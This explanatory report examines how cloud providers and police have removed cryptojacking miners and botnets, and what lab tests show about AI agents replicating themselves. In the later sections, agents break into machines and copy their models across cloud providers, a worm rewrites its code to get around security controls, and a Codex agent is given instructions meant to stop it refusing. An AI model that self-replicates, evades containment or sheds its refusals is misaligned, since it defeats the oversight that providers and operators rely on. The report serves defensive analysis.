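The security company Sysdig found another cryptojacking operation while checking more than 1.7 million container images, the templates from which containers start, on the public library Docker Hub. Brucato (2023) named the operation AMBERSQUID in *AWS's Hidden Threat*. One of its images had passed a scan for known malware, and Sysdig saw what the image did only by running it.

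The attackers' scripts used credentials for victims' AWS accounts, though Brucato doesn't explain how the attackers got them. The scripts could have ordered instances, but a large enough order would have needed AWS's approval for a higher quota. The attackers instead put most of their miners into other services, such as Amplify, which builds web applications, and SageMaker, which trains AI models. These services start computers in the background to do a customer's work, and the miners ran on those computers. Customers are also less likely to watch for intruders in a service like Amplify.

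Brucato simulated the cost to one victim at $2,244 a day. His headline figure of more than $10,000 a day would require the attackers to use more regions and machines than their default settings did. The wallets whose receipts he could list had taken in about $18,000 in total, which a single victim would lose in just over eight days at the simulated rate.

To remove the miners, a victim had to find them in every service the attackers had used, in as many as 16 regions. One script restarted jobs that had stopped, so a victim who stopped the miners without finding the script might see them come back. The attackers opened their first Docker Hub account in May 2022. When Brucato published his findings in September 2023, some of their accounts were still active and one of their applications appeared to be running. He doesn't mention any action by AWS.

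### The November 2025 campaign

AWS itself noticed the November 2025 campaign, in which attackers with stolen credentials had miners running within ten minutes. The credentials had nearly the permissions of an administrator, and the attackers' groups of machines could in theory have grown to almost 14,000.

Quotas presumably stopped the attackers well before that in most accounts. AWS reports that once the groups had reached their limits, the attackers ordered individual machines until they had used up the rest of the quota. They also created dozens of container clusters. The quota therefore capped how much each victim could lose, which is a good reason for providers to keep default quotas low.

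The attackers turned on deletion protection for every machine they launched. AWS offers this feature to prevent accidental deletion, and requests to delete a protected machine fail until somebody turns the protection off. A person who knows about it can do that quickly, but an automatic clean-up program may not be written to handle it. The attackers also created a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing, so a victim who deleted the miners still had the attackers' user in the account.

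AWS did not publish the number of victims or their losses. The attackers' container image had over 100,000 downloads, but one victim could account for many of them. The image is no longer on Docker Hub, although AWS warns that similar ones could appear under other names.

It isn't clear how the campaign ended. AWS described it as ongoing, while TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that AWS had since addressed it and warned that such attacks can easily reappear.

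### How soon mining starts

In 58% of the cases in Google's 2021 sample, attackers downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of getting in, according to SC Magazine. Google concluded that the attackers had scripted the whole sequence and that a person could rarely step in quickly enough.

Google doesn't appear to have published a newer version of that measurement. The more recent figures cover different intervals:

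| What the figure measures | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in to downloading a miner, on Google Cloud | Within 22 seconds in 58% of cases | 2021 |
| From first access to running miners, in the AWS campaign | Within 10 minutes | November 2025 |
| From the announcement of a software flaw to attackers installing miners through it | About 48 hours | Second half of 2025 |
| From break-in to installing further malicious software of any kind | Can be under an hour | 2026 guidance |

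The 48-hour figure is from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) and concerns a flaw in a popular tool for building websites. Google Cloud says the time between a flaw's announcement and mass attacks had shrunk from weeks to days. A customer who installs updates once a month would be too late to prevent such an attack.

Google Cloud also found that attackers entered through flaws in customers' software in 44.5% of the incidents it sampled from the second half of 2025, and through weak or missing passwords and keys in 27.2%. Six months earlier, weak or missing passwords and keys had been the most common way in. This shift makes unusual orders for machines a less useful warning sign.

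If mining can start in seconds, a provider that waits for a sign of trouble can only limit how long the mining lasts. That may be tolerable with a miner, because half an hour of mining costs a victim little, but a program that copies itself could use the same half-hour to reach other accounts.

### Did providers end the campaigns?

Providers seem to have shortened many infections without ending the campaigns behind them. In November 2025, AWS could alert its customers and they could delete the miners, but the attackers would still have had their scripts and any stolen credentials that nobody had found. Attackers also pay nothing for the machines, so a campaign can be profitable even if each infection lasts only a few hours.

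Self-spreading miners are still a problem. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, describes PoeLLM, a newer botnet that breaks into exposed servers, many of them running AI software, and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and look for more victims. Black Lotus Labs discovered it in early June 2026, about two months after it started. By October it had infected more than 3,400 servers.

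Machines infected with the PoeLLM malware find their command server by reading a poem on GitHub. To move them to a new server, the operator changes four words in the poem, and has done so 11 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. A hosting company that shut down one of these servers would have interrupted the botnet only until the operator edited the poem again.

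The published cases may make providers look worse at stopping cryptojacking than they are. Security companies write about campaigns that lasted long enough to be interesting, and a miner that a provider removes in its first minute is unlikely to get a report. Nobody outside the providers can say how many campaigns failed that way.

Shortening infections would also hurt a rogue workload more than a cryptojacker. A cryptojacker keeps whatever a machine earned before the infection was removed, but a rogue workload needs its copies to last long enough to replicate.

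### Why miners are easier to recognise

Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and shares out the earnings. The addresses of popular pools are well known, and GuardDuty flagged connections to mining addresses in the November 2025 campaign. Miners also tend to keep a processor busy for hours with the same recognisable calculations.

Providers would probably do worse against a rogue AI agent than they have against cryptojacking, because an agent doesn't need a mining pool and its use of a model looks much like an ordinary customer's. If an agent mined cryptocurrency to earn money, as an experimental agent called ROME did, a provider could catch it the same way as any other miner. But an agent that earned money by writing code for clients would show no signs of mining.

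Recognising miners isn't always easy either, because customers' weather models and AI training also keep processors busy all day. Google Cloud advises customers to label projects that do this kind of heavy computing, so that their staff can tell it from an attack.

Some mining malware also hides the load it puts on a machine. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes malware that alters the software a machine uses to report its AI chips' activity. A customer checking from inside the machine could see a busy chip as idle. The provider might still notice the chip's electricity use, which it can measure from outside.

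### Stealing a model instead of a machine

Thieves have also begun to steal access to large language models, which is more expensive than processor time. In LLMjacking, they use stolen credentials to run models that a cloud or AI company hosts, and the owner of the credentials gets the bill. Sysdig, which coined the term, described the first case in May 2024. The attackers had a script that checked whether stolen credentials worked at ten AI services, and they apparently meant to sell the access to other criminals.

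Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose $46,080 a day. At the time, an AWS customer could process up to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute with Claude 2. This came to $8 a minute at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, and Sysdig assumed that the thief would use the full allowance in each of four regions all day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for newer models.

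These are worst cases, but at least one real loss grew faster. MSSP Alert reports that an attack left a victim owing $30,000 after three hours, or $10,000 an hour.

Much of the use was trivial. About 95% of the requests whose contents Sysdig analysed were for role-play, often sexual. One user wanted help with a university project about chatbots; the student was in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services.

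An API-dependent replicator could use stolen access in the same way, and would have a stronger reason to, because it can't choose its next step without a model. Access to a model might also be easier to steal than access to AI chips. In the November 2025 intrusion that Sysdig reconstructed, the intruder used the victim's account to run hosted models from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, among others. The intruder then tried and failed to rent a high-performance AI machine, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), before getting the eight-chip machine that ran for five minutes.

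People have already connected agents to stolen models. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy AI servers to power hacking tools. Two of the tools were autonomous programs that test whether systems can be broken into, and the third was an OpenAI Codex agent with instructions meant to stop it from refusing requests. The decoys imitated self-hosted servers left open to the internet. On a real server of this kind, only the owner or the hosting provider could cut the agent off, because the queries would never reach an AI company.

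When a cloud company hosts the model, revoking a stolen credential ends that credential's access, and there is no machine to clean up. But thieves can pool many stolen credentials behind one piece of software, so losing one may not matter much to them. They have also learned to limit the evidence they leave. In the first case Sysdig saw, the attackers checked whether an account recorded users' prompts, and later attackers turned that recording off. AWS still logged which model someone had used, but not the prompts.

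### Who pays the bill

The victim usually owes the charges, at least at first. AWS says the November 2025 attacks took place in the "customer domain", the part of cloud security for which it holds customers responsible. This is partly fair, because customers choose who gets a key and what the key can do, and they can set billing alerts.

A provider may lose nothing directly when someone mines cryptocurrency in a customer's stolen account. If the customer pays the bill, the provider has sold more computing than it otherwise would have. It still has reasons to act, since a customer with an unexpectedly large bill may refuse to pay or move to a competitor, and miners take up machines that other customers want.

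Providers are worse off when thieves open their own accounts. Charles Parks left two providers with $3.5 million in unpaid bills, and PurpleUrchin mined using computing time that providers gave away. These losses give providers an obvious reason to improve their checks on new accounts.

Google gives customers credits when its scanner misses mining, so it bears some of the cost of stolen accounts and has a financial reason to improve the scanner. The offer covers only customers of its Premium security service, who may not include the small firms least able to afford a large bill.

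If a rogue workload paid for its own account, no one would dispute the bill. The provider would be earning money from it and would need some other reason to investigate.

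## What do botnet takedowns show about removing software that copies itself?

Police and technology companies have been breaking up botnets for almost two decades. Their takedowns are probably the best record of what it takes to remove software from machines that belong to thousands or millions of different people. Unlike victims of cryptojacking, who usually find out when the bill arrives, the owners of machines in a botnet may never find out, because the machines still work and the operator uses them to target other people.

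### How defenders break up a botnet

Most infected machines have to get their instructions from elsewhere. The malware typically looks up a domain name to get the address of a command server, then connects to that server to download instructions. Defenders can interrupt this process at several points.

| Method | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing command servers | The current source of orders | The malware, and any other server it can find |
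| Taking over domain names, or registering them first | The usual way to find a command server | The malware, and any other route to it |
| Sinkholing | Contact with the operator | The malware, though defenders learn which machines have it |
| Sending an uninstaller | The malware on machines that receive it | Machines that are offline, and other malware |
| Patching | The way into new machines | Machines already infected |
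| Arresting operators | The people who would rebuild | The malware, and rivals who want the machines |

Sinkholing means redirecting infected machines to a harmless server. If defenders control a domain name that the malware looks up, they can point it to their own server. An infected machine then connects to that server, which exposes the machine's address and sends it no orders. Defenders can pass the address to the machine's internet provider, which can warn the owner.

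Sinkholes are also a good way to count infected devices. *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers took over one of the Kimwolf botnet's command domains and saw about 2.7 million IP addresses in three days. They estimated from this that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices.

An uninstaller goes further than sinkholing because it changes the infected machine. Malware often has an update function, and defenders who control the command server can use it to send a program that removes the malware. Courts and police are more cautious about this because the machines' owners haven't agreed to it.

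### Conficker and 50,000 names a day

Conficker was a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Zeigast's *Conficker Sinkhole* reports that after defenders blocked the worm's first few domain names, its author switched to a formula that used the date to generate 500 new names a day. Infected machines checked those names for instructions, so the worm's author had to register only one to reach some of the machines.

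But the formula was inside every copy of the worm, so anyone who took a copy apart could work out next month's domain names. Defenders started registering the names before the author could, and pointed them to a sinkhole, a server the defenders controlled.

Buying hundreds of domain names a day is expensive. From January 2009, security companies, domain sellers and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks botnets, coordinated the work. They brought in the operators of all eight top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org) that the worm used. According to CircleID (2009), these operators could block names faster and far more cheaply than a buyer could register them.

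On March 4, investigators discovered a new version of Conficker. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) explains that from April 1, this version would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains. The defenders had four weeks to prepare for a hundred times as many names as before. Many of the added top-level domains belonged to individual countries, so staff at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, asked each registry to block or register its share of the names.

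The defenders, who came to call themselves the Conficker Working Group (2010), considered their biggest success to be keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet. They gave much of the credit to ICANN and to the country registries, which cooperated.

Despite that success, somebody could evidently still deliver new software to at least part of the botnet without using a blocked domain name. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that the worm had begun to use a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines pass files and orders directly to one another. In April 2009, another version became active on machines that already had Conficker. That version removed itself in May but left the peer-to-peer network in place.

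The defenders did much worse at cleaning up. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's biggest failure was that it couldn't repair the infected computers. The worm made this harder by blocking access to websites that offered a fix. According to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011), millions of machines still had Conficker in January 2011, about two years after the coordinated blocking began. Microsoft's $250,000 reward doesn't seem to have led to the arrest of the worm's author.

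Hosting companies played only a small part in these takedowns. Most of the infected computers were in homes and offices, where hosting companies could not turn them off, and registries controlled the domain names.

### Gameover Zeus, a network without a central server

Gameover Zeus appeared in 2011 and stole banking passwords. It also delivered CryptoLocker, which encrypted victims' files for ransom. Researchers estimated that Gameover Zeus had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to the law firm Hunton (2014).

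Police had already disrupted earlier versions of the Zeus malware. Sophos notes that Gameover Zeus was harder to disrupt because its operators controlled it mainly through peer-to-peer communication. Each infected computer kept a list of others and got its updates and orders through them, so defenders had no single server to seize.

The lists were the weak point because an infected computer had to accept new entries to replace machines that went offline. Defenders could send it the addresses of their own machines and crowd out the real ones. Once a computer's list contained only defenders' machines, the operators could no longer reach it through the list. As a backup, the malware used a formula like Conficker's to generate domain names. Defenders had to block those names at the same time, or the operators could have used them to send out a new list.

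The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency, Europol and several companies took over the network on May 30, 2014. The US Justice Department announced the operation three days later, according to the Shadowserver Foundation (2014). Shadowserver supplied servers and collected data on infected machines so that others could notify the victims. Hosting companies again mattered less than the people who understood the malware's design.

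The original network never recovered. US prosecutors charged its alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him in Russia. By July 2014, researchers had found a new version of the malware, which used no peer-to-peer network and seems to have stayed much smaller.

Authorities used a similar technique on August 31, 2026, against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since at least 2003. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the operation cut more than 15,000 computers off from the botnet's operators. A researcher at CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the operation, called it the company's most complex botnet takeover so far. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists actions in four countries.

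Defenders can take over a botnet that has no central server, but Sality had lasted 23 years before they took it over. The method also depends on every copy following the same fixed rules about which peers to trust. Once researchers had worked out the rules from one copy, they could exploit them on all the others.

### TrickBot survived and helped Emotet return

TrickBot began in 2016 as another program for stealing bank logins. Its operators later used it to install other criminals' malware, including ransomware. Microsoft put the total number of infected machines at over a million.

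In late September 2020, somebody sent computers infected with TrickBot a false settings file that cut them off from their command servers. The Washington Post reported that US Cyber Command, part of the American military, was responsible. On October 12, Microsoft announced that a US court had allowed it to have hosting companies disable the servers.

Hosting companies played a much larger part here than in the Conficker case. Within about a week, Microsoft and its partners had shut down 62 of the 69 servers Microsoft first identified. The other seven were hacked devices such as routers, which no hosting company could simply switch off. In the same week the operators added 59 servers, and the defenders disabled 58 of them.

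Microsoft had taken down 120 of 128 TrickBot servers but said it expected the operators to try to rebuild. They did, and TrickBot was infecting new machines again by early 2021. The operators abandoned it about a year later.

Police went further with Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and sold access to the machines it infected. On January 27, 2021, Europol announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of it. Police substituted their own file for the malware on servers they controlled, and infected computers downloaded that file as a routine update. From then on, those computers contacted only police servers. The file also contained an uninstaller set to run on April 25.

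The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet in the nine and a half months before the takedown. It also said the police file wouldn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed, which often included TrickBot.

In November 2021, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet on computers it controlled. Emotet had been gone for less than ten months. The police had removed nearly everything that belonged to Emotet itself, but its operators, or people close to them, could start again using TrickBot, which defenders had left running in 2020.

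### Aisuru, Kimwolf and three million home devices

The largest recent botnets consist mainly of cheap home devices such as routers, cameras and Android TV boxes. Operators rent these botnets out, often for denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working.

US authorities took down the RapperBot botnet in August 2025, seizing its servers and charging its alleged leader. Meyer (2026), in *The $30 attack box*, puts RapperBot at 30,000 to 50,000 machines, which made it the largest attack botnet that the network company Nokia was then tracking. A rival botnet, Aisuru, took over some of those machines and grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. In CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, Chris Formosa of the network company Lumen says that the seizure and arrest helped Aisuru and its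 offshoot, Kimwolf, reach full strength.

Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025 and roughly three million at its peak, by Meyer's estimate. It grew quickly because its operators had found a flaw in residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. The flaw let Kimwolf reach devices inside home networks that are normally inaccessible from the internet.

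Defenders tried several measures over the next six months.

Lumen, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, started null-routing Kimwolf's command servers in October. Paganini reports that the operators had the botnet working again within hours. Lumen continued and blocked more than 550 servers linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf in four months, or four to five a day. That may have kept the operators busy and limited what they could do, but it didn't stop Kimwolf from growing to millions of devices.

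Domain takedowns interrupted Kimwolf twice in December. Its developers responded by rebuilding its command system to survive such takedowns, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Closing the flaw had more effect. The security start-up Synthient disclosed it on January 2, 2026, and dozens of proxy services fixed their networks. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks were far easier for network operators to handle. But Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that the disclosure had slowed Kimwolf only "somewhat", and several new botnets were copying its method and competing for the same devices.

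On March 19, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, and some of their attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second.

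Cloud companies were more useful here than in any of the earlier cases, because the operators had been renting from them. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* reports that an affidavit lists virtual servers at the hosting company DigitalOcean as Kimwolf command servers. The Justice Department thanked DigitalOcean, AWS, Google and Oracle, among others, for their help. In July, Google disabled accounts and services that a proxy network called NetNut had been using to control malware. None of these companies could act directly on the infected TV boxes in people's homes.

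Police searched the Ottawa home of Kimwolf's alleged operator on the day of the March seizures and took several devices. They arrested him two months later, on May 20, according to Krebs on Security (2026). He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

### Did the March takedown work?

Cloudflare counts the attacks it blocks, including those above one terabit per second, which usually require a very large botnet.

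| 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second | Action against botnets |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 130 | Proxy flaw disclosed, January 2; servers seized, March 19 |
| April to June | 805 | Alleged Kimwolf operator arrested, May 20 |
| July to September | 251 | Google acts against NetNut, July |

In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the fall from 805 attacks to 251 may reflect the March takedown. The timing doesn't fit very well, because that number rose sixfold in the three months after the seizures, and attacks overall peaked in April, according to the company's first-half report (Cloudflare, 2026). Even after the fall, the third-quarter figure was almost double the first-quarter figure.

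The arrest in May fits the later fall better, but that could also be a coincidence, because police in 21 countries were acting against people who buy or sell denial-of-service attacks around the same time. Cloudflare sees only the attacks on its own customers, and a few busy criminals could account for several hundred attacks.

The number of infected devices is less encouraging. In Meyer's data, the number of machines taking part in attacks on an average day rose from one million to eight million over the year to about May 2026. He lists three new malware families that appeared in March, one of them the day after the seizures. Another, Drifter, soon produced an attack of 2.6 terabits per second from only 80,000 machines.

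Some of the code has come back too. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026) describes Dysphoria, a botnet of more than 200,000 machines that is partly descended from JackSkid. Dysphoria has started relaying commands through infected machines, which makes it harder for hosting companies to cut off.

It isn't clear how many of Kimwolf's former devices still belong to a botnet. The takedown probably ended Kimwolf as a business, at least for a time, but other criminals could infect the same devices in the same way.

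### Why some takedowns lasted longer

Takedowns lasted longest when defenders took control of how infected machines found their orders. Defenders seized nearly all of Conficker's domain names at once, and both Gameover Zeus's peer-to-peer network and its backup. Null-routing one command server at a time was much less effective. Kimwolf's operators needed only one working server and could rent another. TrickBot's operators replaced servers almost as fast as Microsoft could remove them.

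To take down a botnet, defenders need some central point they can act on, even if it isn't a server. For Conficker, it was the formula that generated its domain names. For Gameover Zeus, it was a set of rules that all the copies shared. Kimwolf depended on a flaw in a limited number of proxy services, so Synthient could contact those services.

A thorough takeover needs long preparation, which the botnet's operators may notice. The Conficker group had to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and the Emotet operation involved eight countries. A provider that finds a rogue workload on its own machines can act much sooner, but if it acts alone, it will probably get a result more like Lumen's.

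### Infected machines outlive the takedown

Defenders removed the malware from most infected machines in only one of these cases, Emotet, and they could do so only because the machines accepted updates from a server the police controlled. In the other cases, defenders stopped commands from reaching the machines and left the owners to remove the malware.

Many owners don't clean up their infected computers. A warning from an internet provider looks a lot like a scam, and owners have little reason to fix a computer that seems to work. Cheap home devices are harder to fix, since some manufacturers never issue security updates. Some devices are already infected when they arrive. The botnet in Krebs on Security's November 2026 report included 1.3 million TV boxes that, according to Google, came from the manufacturer with malware installed. That malware didn't spread by copying itself, but owners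 can do little about devices like these.

An infected machine is a danger even when nobody controls it, because another criminal can exploit the same weakness. The Aisuru botnet acquired machines from RapperBot this way.

Cloud providers have a large advantage over home networks in removing self-copying software, because they can stop an infected machine and refuse to restart it until the customer has rebuilt it. No botnet defender has had such control over three million TV boxes. Cloudflare tries to help hosting and network companies use this control by giving them a free list of machines on their networks that take part in attacks, and more than 800 networks have signed up.

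### What if there is nobody to arrest?

These cases give some support to the idea that operators rebuild unless police arrest them. TrickBot's operators were free and rebuilt within months. Emotet came back after police had taken all its main servers. A new version of Gameover Zeus appeared while the man charged with running the original was still at large. But Conficker's author also seems to have escaped arrest and never regained full control. RapperBot's machines moved to a rival while its alleged leader was facing charges. An arrest removes one person who knows how to rebuild, but it doesn't help much if others know how and the machines are still vulnerable.

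A rogue workload may have no operator. With ordinary malware, this would help defenders, because nobody would rent new command servers, fix the program after a takedown or design a new version. Conficker was almost in this position after 2009. It stayed on millions of computers for years and could still spread without orders, but it did far less harm than people had feared because nobody could direct most of the copies.

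An AI agent differs from a botnet because each copy could do some of the operator's work. If a copy lost access to a server, it might rent or steal another, and if one method of spreading stopped working, it might try to find a second. Arresting the person who started the agent would not prevent this. A takedown would have to remove every copy that could rebuild, or at least remove copies faster than the survivors could replace them.

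Sinkholing keeps infected machines from doing anything new by cutting them off from their orders, so it would lose most of its value against a workload that decides for itself what to do. If the copies contacted one another to share information, defenders could still use a sinkhole to count and locate them. An uninstaller would be even less reliable, because it would work only if the copies accepted software from outside and ran it without checking what it did.

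There might still be a central point. For an API-dependent replicator, it would be the company that hosts the model. For a weight-carrying replicator, defenders would have to look for something else the copies share, such as a flaw they all use to break in or a place they download the model from. Kimwolf shows that closing a shared flaw can slow the spread considerably but may not end it.

Without an operator, investigators would also lose a source of evidence. An operator's computer may contain passwords, payment records and lists of servers, and US investigators say they connected the Ottawa suspect to Kimwolf partly through records of his accounts and transactions. If there were no operator, most of that information would instead be on the infected machines.

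## How far can AI agents spread by themselves in tests?

An AI agent that could rebuild its own network after a takedown would be harder to remove than an ordinary botnet. Most of the evidence that agents can spread comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers give an agent some machines to reach and count the working copies. The results have improved quickly since 2025, but the researchers simplified parts of the task, including some that a cloud provider could make harder.

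### Where identity checks stopped the models in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for autonomous replication partly because it might be especially hard to reverse. The institute thinks the effects of such replication could range from a nuisance, such as a malicious spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five leading models.

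The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. These scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of its attempts would score about 50%. This scoring is reasonable for a program that can keep trying, but it overstates the model's chances if a failed attempt would alert a defender.

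The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing KYC checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they might soon if they improved in these areas or had human help.

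This is some evidence in favour of identity checks, but it is based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind today's models. The main 2026 tests did not include an identity check, because agents broke into machines or started with access to them. It is therefore hard to say whether a current agent could open an account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not.

Black and colleagues also scored each skill separately. A replicator has to use them in sequence, and one failure can end the attempt. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each of eight steps, it would complete all eight only about 17% of the time.

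### From breaking in to running a copy

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could both break into a target and copy themselves onto it. Earlier researchers had got a Qwen model to copy itself in 70% of attempts, but they had given it direct access to the target.

In each run, the researchers put the agent and a vulnerable website in separate containers on a server with AI chips. They told the agent to break into the website's container, install a model there and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy of the model answered a query. Agents built on Claude and GPT installed Qwen instead of their own models.

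| Model directing the agent | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
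| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. Stronger models have come out since, so repeating the test would probably produce higher rates.

Some of the success rates are higher because they leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would cut its success rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals are less of an obstacle for a workload that runs an open-weight model, because whoever controls the machine can get around the model's safety training.

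Copying the model was harder for the agents than breaking into the target. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse. It then started a second agent to copy the model, but that agent found the model's files in only 26% of runs. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%.

The websites were also easier to break into than a well-run machine should be, because each had one low-difficulty flaw and no other defences. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade built a public simulator that projects how agents would spread if they did equally well in the real world. The simulator's projections are best read as a worst case, since many real machines are better protected.

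### Three copies in under three hours

Palisade Research also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. In the container tests, the original Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its attacks. Its copies succeeded in 9% of their attacks on a second target, and the copies made there succeeded in 6% of their attacks on a third. At these rates, with one attempt at each stage, about one chain in a thousand would produce three copies, though a real replicator could try again after a failure.

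The researchers then tested a chain of copies across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine and copied its model, tools and instructions there. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Making the three copies took two hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the test.

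The four machines came from three commercial cloud companies, so the agent had spread from one provider to another. But the researchers had rented all the machines themselves, supplied each with a powerful AI chip, and set each up so that the agent could find the next one. The agent didn't need an account or money, and there was no unsuspecting victim to complain to the providers.

In some of the container runs, agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, instead of copying it from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this to them. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and defenders can't assume that such a large transfer will come from another infected machine.

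The researchers tested whether agents could replicate when told to, so the results don't show whether an agent would choose to. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI acting on its own. In either case, a provider would have to remove the copies.

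### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested a worm on a wider range of targets in June 2026. Their network of 33 virtual machines imitated a company's, with servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one AI chip, and the researchers didn't retrain it. They released the worm from a single machine, let it run for seven days without help, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

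On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In the longest chains, seven generations of copies followed the original.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It was slow because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate at first, then more slowly as the easy targets ran out. Because the number did not keep doubling, a doubling time calculated from these runs would be misleading.

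The worm gained full control of a machine in only 44% of attempts. The others fell short mostly because of mistakes in the code it wrote. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine again, and some of these later attempts succeeded. A defender who blocks one attack therefore can't assume that the machine is safe.

The researchers made several things easier than they would be in a well-defended company:

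- Every machine had at least one vulnerability that the researchers had planted.
- The network was flat, meaning that every machine could contact every other.
- No machine had antivirus software, an active firewall or a program watching for intruders.
- The worm had ready-made tools for copying itself. Without them, it kept making errors when it tried to install its own software. With them, it started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over.
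- A shared pool of AI chips ran the model during the main experiments, so the worm didn't have to install a model on each suitable machine.

Guan and colleagues tested that last step separately, on machines with their own chips. The worm installed and started everything it needed in 69% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster in the main experiments than it would have from a single chip.

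They also held the worm back by giving it no tools for hiding and leaving out features that would make it harder to remove. They kept it from using any API keys or cloud accounts it might find, to show that it could spread without them. A worm that used them could obtain stronger models or more machines, but model companies and cloud providers could revoke those keys and accounts.

Patching quickly might not stop such a worm. The researchers prepared three more machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. With published information about those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

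The researchers' containment worked, which is probably the most encouraging result for cloud providers. The worm sometimes rewrote its code after a failure, including to get around security controls inside the test machines. The researchers therefore relied on barriers in the hypervisor and the surrounding computers, where the worm couldn't change them. The hypervisor blocked outgoing traffic by default, and a separate system supplied stored copies of software that the worm would normally download from the internet.

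Cloud firewalls also sit outside the customer's machine, but the researchers blocked traffic by default. A provider can't do that to every customer, because customers rent machines to serve people on the internet, so it has to find the infected machine first.

### Could small models spread without a data centre?

A replicator that needs powerful AI chips can run in few places, and cloud companies own many of them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how much a replicator could do with cheaper hardware. Anthropic, where they both work, published the results on October 12.

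Researchers first asked a nine-billion-parameter model to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary malware, by contrast, may fail on a device its author didn't plan for.

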